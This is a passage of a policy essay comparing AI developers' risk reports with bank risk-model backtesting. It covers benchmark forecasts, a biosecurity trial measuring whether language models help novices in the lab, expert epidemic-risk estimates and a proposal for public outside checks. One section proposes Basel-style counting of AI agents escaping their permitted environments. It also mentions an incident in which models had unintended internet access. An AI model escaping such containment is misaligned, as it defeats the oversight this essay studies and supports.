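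The current version, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Internal models approach*, renames the yellow zone amber and sets the multiplier between 1.5 and 2. A trading desk with more than 12 exceptions in a year must switch to the standard method. If a bank can't produce its VaR or its profit for a day, that day counts as an exception. Anthropic treated the missing answer in its February staff survey the opposite way.

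### Waiting 69 years

Suppose an AI model has a 1% chance each year of causing a catastrophe. The chance of getting through *n* years without one is 0.99ⁿ, which falls to one half when

*n* = ln 0.5 / ln 0.99 ≈ 69 years

Years without a catastrophe also do little to separate a good estimate from a bad one. Suppose the developer puts the yearly risk at 0.1% and a critic puts it at 1%. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is 99% if the developer is right and 90% if the critic is right, so such a decade would favour the developer by only 1.1 to 1. It would take about 254 years without a catastrophe to favour the developer by ten to one. A single catastrophe in the first year would favour the critic by ten to one, but that evidence would come only after the harm had occurred.

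Banks can't backtest rare disasters either. The Basel test works for losses that should occur two or three times a year, so a bank that has always stayed in the green zone may still have badly misjudged the risk of a once-in-a-century crash. Some asset values, such as the gas contract's, also take many years to test.

The comparison with asset values fails where it matters most, on the developer's overall verdict, because no regulator can wait to see whether a rating of "low" risk was correct. But that verdict depends on narrower claims, such as how fast models are improving and how much they help an amateur, and people can test some of those within a year.

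### Forecasts of benchmark scores

In one survey, 421 people, many of them early in their AI careers, forecast the best scores AI models would reach on several benchmarks by the end of 2025. Epoch AI, a research group, compared the forecasts with the results.

| Benchmark | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
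| SWE-bench Verified (faults in real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |

The largest miss was on hacking, which is also the ability closest to a capability threshold. Epoch AI suggests this was partly because many respondents expected developers to avoid publishing high hacking scores, which would invite scrutiny, but developers published them. Forecasts can also overestimate progress. The scenario *AI 2027* predicted a score of 85% on the software test by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%, according to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*.

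The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from medium to high. The median respondent put the chance at 30%, and OpenAI did raise the rating. But OpenAI decides the rating itself, and it first applied the high level as a precaution. The forecast therefore tested how well respondents could predict OpenAI's decisions, and only indirectly how well they could judge the danger of its models.

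Getting from a score to a risk estimate is harder. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments. Most of those surveyed expected this after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025. That result showed their date was wrong, but nobody can check the 1.5% estimate in the same way.

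Such estimates can at least be checked for consistency. Later in 2025, after o3 had met the condition, the institute surveyed 77 experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions). Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that their median estimate was still 0.3%. The panels were not identical, and the later one used a slightly broader definition of an outbreak. Even so, the fivefold increase that the earlier experts had expected from this ability doesn't seem to have appeared in later estimates.

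### A trial with novices

A controlled trial is the most direct test of whether a model helps amateurs. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading large language models (LLMs) from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off. Both groups worked without an instructor in a fully equipped laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The three main tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a stand-in virus, which together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence.

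Five of the 76 people with only the internet (6.6%) finished all three tasks, as did four of the 77 with AI (5.2%). The median forecaster in the institute's survey had expected 12% of the internet-only group and 27% of the AI group to finish.

This result would be weak evidence for a developer's claim that its models don't help, because so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed an effect. If AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial of this size would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it. The people with AI also got further on 21 of the 22 steps tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks after the fact, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial probably rules out a very large effect, but not a modest one, for the models of mid-2025, at least for users with this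 much training.

In the same month, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reported that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with only the internet. Those tasks were done on a computer and didn't require laboratory skills such as keeping cells alive. A developer writing a risk report could accurately cite either "no significant difference" or "four times more accurate".

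Trials are also slow. Four leading models came out during this one, and the results appeared six months after it ended. A researcher who helped run the trial, writing for METR (2026), proposes a new trial about every six months, with quicker benchmark tests for each model in between. This would work only if a developer can tighten its safeguards after release, which it can't do once it has published a model's weights.

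The trial cost $1.9 million, and Anthropic's planned spending on evaluation with Accenture would pay for about a hundred such trials a year. The same researcher thinks skilled staff are harder to find than money, since the trial occupied a team of four for more than a year. The trial also included only novices. Nobody has run a comparable trial on whether AI helps a team of experts design something new, and such a trial would be harder to run and score.

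### Repeat tests, incident counts and revised estimates

No second team appears to have repeated the trial. The closest thing is *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026), a reanalysis by the biosecurity group SecureBio and the research institute RAND. The researchers read the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models had often given wrong advice, including about which DNA fragments to use and how to join them.

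This should change how a regulator interprets the trial's low success rate. One explanation was that laboratory work takes practice no chatbot can supply, which would be a lasting obstacle for amateurs. If bad advice was also to blame, better models could remove part of the obstacle, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models gave more accurate advice. A risk report written in late 2026 that still relied on the trial would be using evidence about models that developers had since replaced.

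There is also no shared count of incidents relative to the number of runs, though developers have disclosed individual failures, such as Anthropic's tests with unintended internet access. New York's upcoming incident-reporting requirement may help.

A regulator with such a count could use the Basel zones almost unchanged. Suppose a developer forecasts that its AI agents will leave their permitted environment once in 100,000 runs, and it runs them 250,000 times in a quarter. If the forecast is right, the developer should see about 2.5 escapes, with an 11% chance of five or more and a 0.03% chance of ten or more, the same chances as for the bank.

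The developer would have to monitor its runs well enough to notice an escape, and it should face some penalty for the runs it doesn't monitor, as a bank does for days with missing figures. One faulty setting might cause thousands of escapes at once, so a regulator would need to count separate causes as well as escapes. The Basle Committee faced a similar problem when a single market upheaval produced many exceptions. A low rate of minor escapes wouldn't prove that a catastrophic one was unlikely, although a high rate would be a good reason to doubt the developer's control.

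Some estimates have been recomputed with better data. After the 2025 trial, the institute showed its forecasters the result and asked them again about the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028. Of the 65 who replied, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and 9 raised them, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Their estimates also moved closer together, but they had seen one another's forecasts, which weakens the convergence as evidence.

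Developers have also revised their ratings, as Anthropic did for biological and chemical weapons in August. But Anthropic changed an adjective, so outsiders can't tell how far off the first estimate was. When JPMorgan corrected its VaR, they had two figures to compare.

### Danger in common units

Researchers can roughly express different dangers in the same unit. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* considers AI that lets an extra 10% of science graduates make a pathogen as complex as influenza and helps them plan an attack. It estimates that the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. That would mean 12,000 additional expected deaths a year, or a cost of about $100 billion. The rise in probability and the added deaths together imply about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic.

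A regulator could compare such a figure with the harm expected from cyberattacks, or with the cost of a safeguard. The experts in the institute's earlier survey put the yearly epidemic risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza. They lowered that to 0.4% if AI models were also better protected against jailbreaks and screening of DNA orders were mandatory. Their baseline was 0.3%, so those measures would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk.

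These numbers are far less certain than most asset values. In the later survey, the middle half of the first-round forecasts ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. Even among the forecasters who had best predicted the trial's results, the middle half of forecasts spanned a factor of about 70. By comparison, assuming a gas cost 20 cents lower only doubled the contract's value.

Schuett and colleagues asked specialists to rate statements about thresholds from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The average rating was 1.23 for the statement that reliable methods for estimating risk are lacking, and zero for the statement that a model should be barred automatically once its estimated risk passes a limit. The size of the disagreement therefore weakens the comparison with asset values more than the lack of a unit does. A regulator could ask developers today to state risk in expected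 deaths, but letting one company's central estimate decide a release would be unwise.

### Mixed motives, honest errors and lawsuits

A developer that gains from a high rating of its model's abilities also gains from a generous rating of its safeguards. The most profitable pair of findings is probably that the model is extremely capable and that its safeguards are good enough, which is what OpenAI concluded about Astra in September 2026. That conclusion may well have been right, but given this incentive, an outside reviewer should look especially hard at the safeguards.

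Mixed motives also make a company's estimate harder to interpret, so this objection strengthens the case for outside checks. A reader who doesn't know whether a developer was trying to reassure regulators or impress customers can't tell whether to adjust the estimate up or down. Of the 98 statements in the survey by Schuett and colleagues, the one about conflicts of interest in setting thresholds had the second-highest average agreement, at 1.54.

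The distinction between fraud and honest error weakens the comparison with Enron. It barely affects the comparison with the banks, which often needed only to choose a convenient method, not to commit fraud. Honest people can also be badly wrong, so outside checks would be useful even if every developer were honest. The virologists who forecast the 2025 trial overestimated what novices could do, expecting 30% to succeed with the internet alone and 40% with AI, roughly five and eight times the actual rates. The earlier panel of experts had underestimated how soon AI would match top virologists.

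Lawsuits are a weaker protection against AI risk than against false accounts. Enron's shareholders could sue over the money they lost. People harmed by an AI model might also be able to sue, but a developer could not pay damages greater than the company's worth, and no payment could compensate people who had died.

For these reasons, a public body should pay for some of the checks and choose who does them. A government institute could run the novice trial twice a year, using the same tasks and the latest models. If each trial cost as much as the first, this would cost $3.8 million a year, and the institute could publish the results without any developer's consent.
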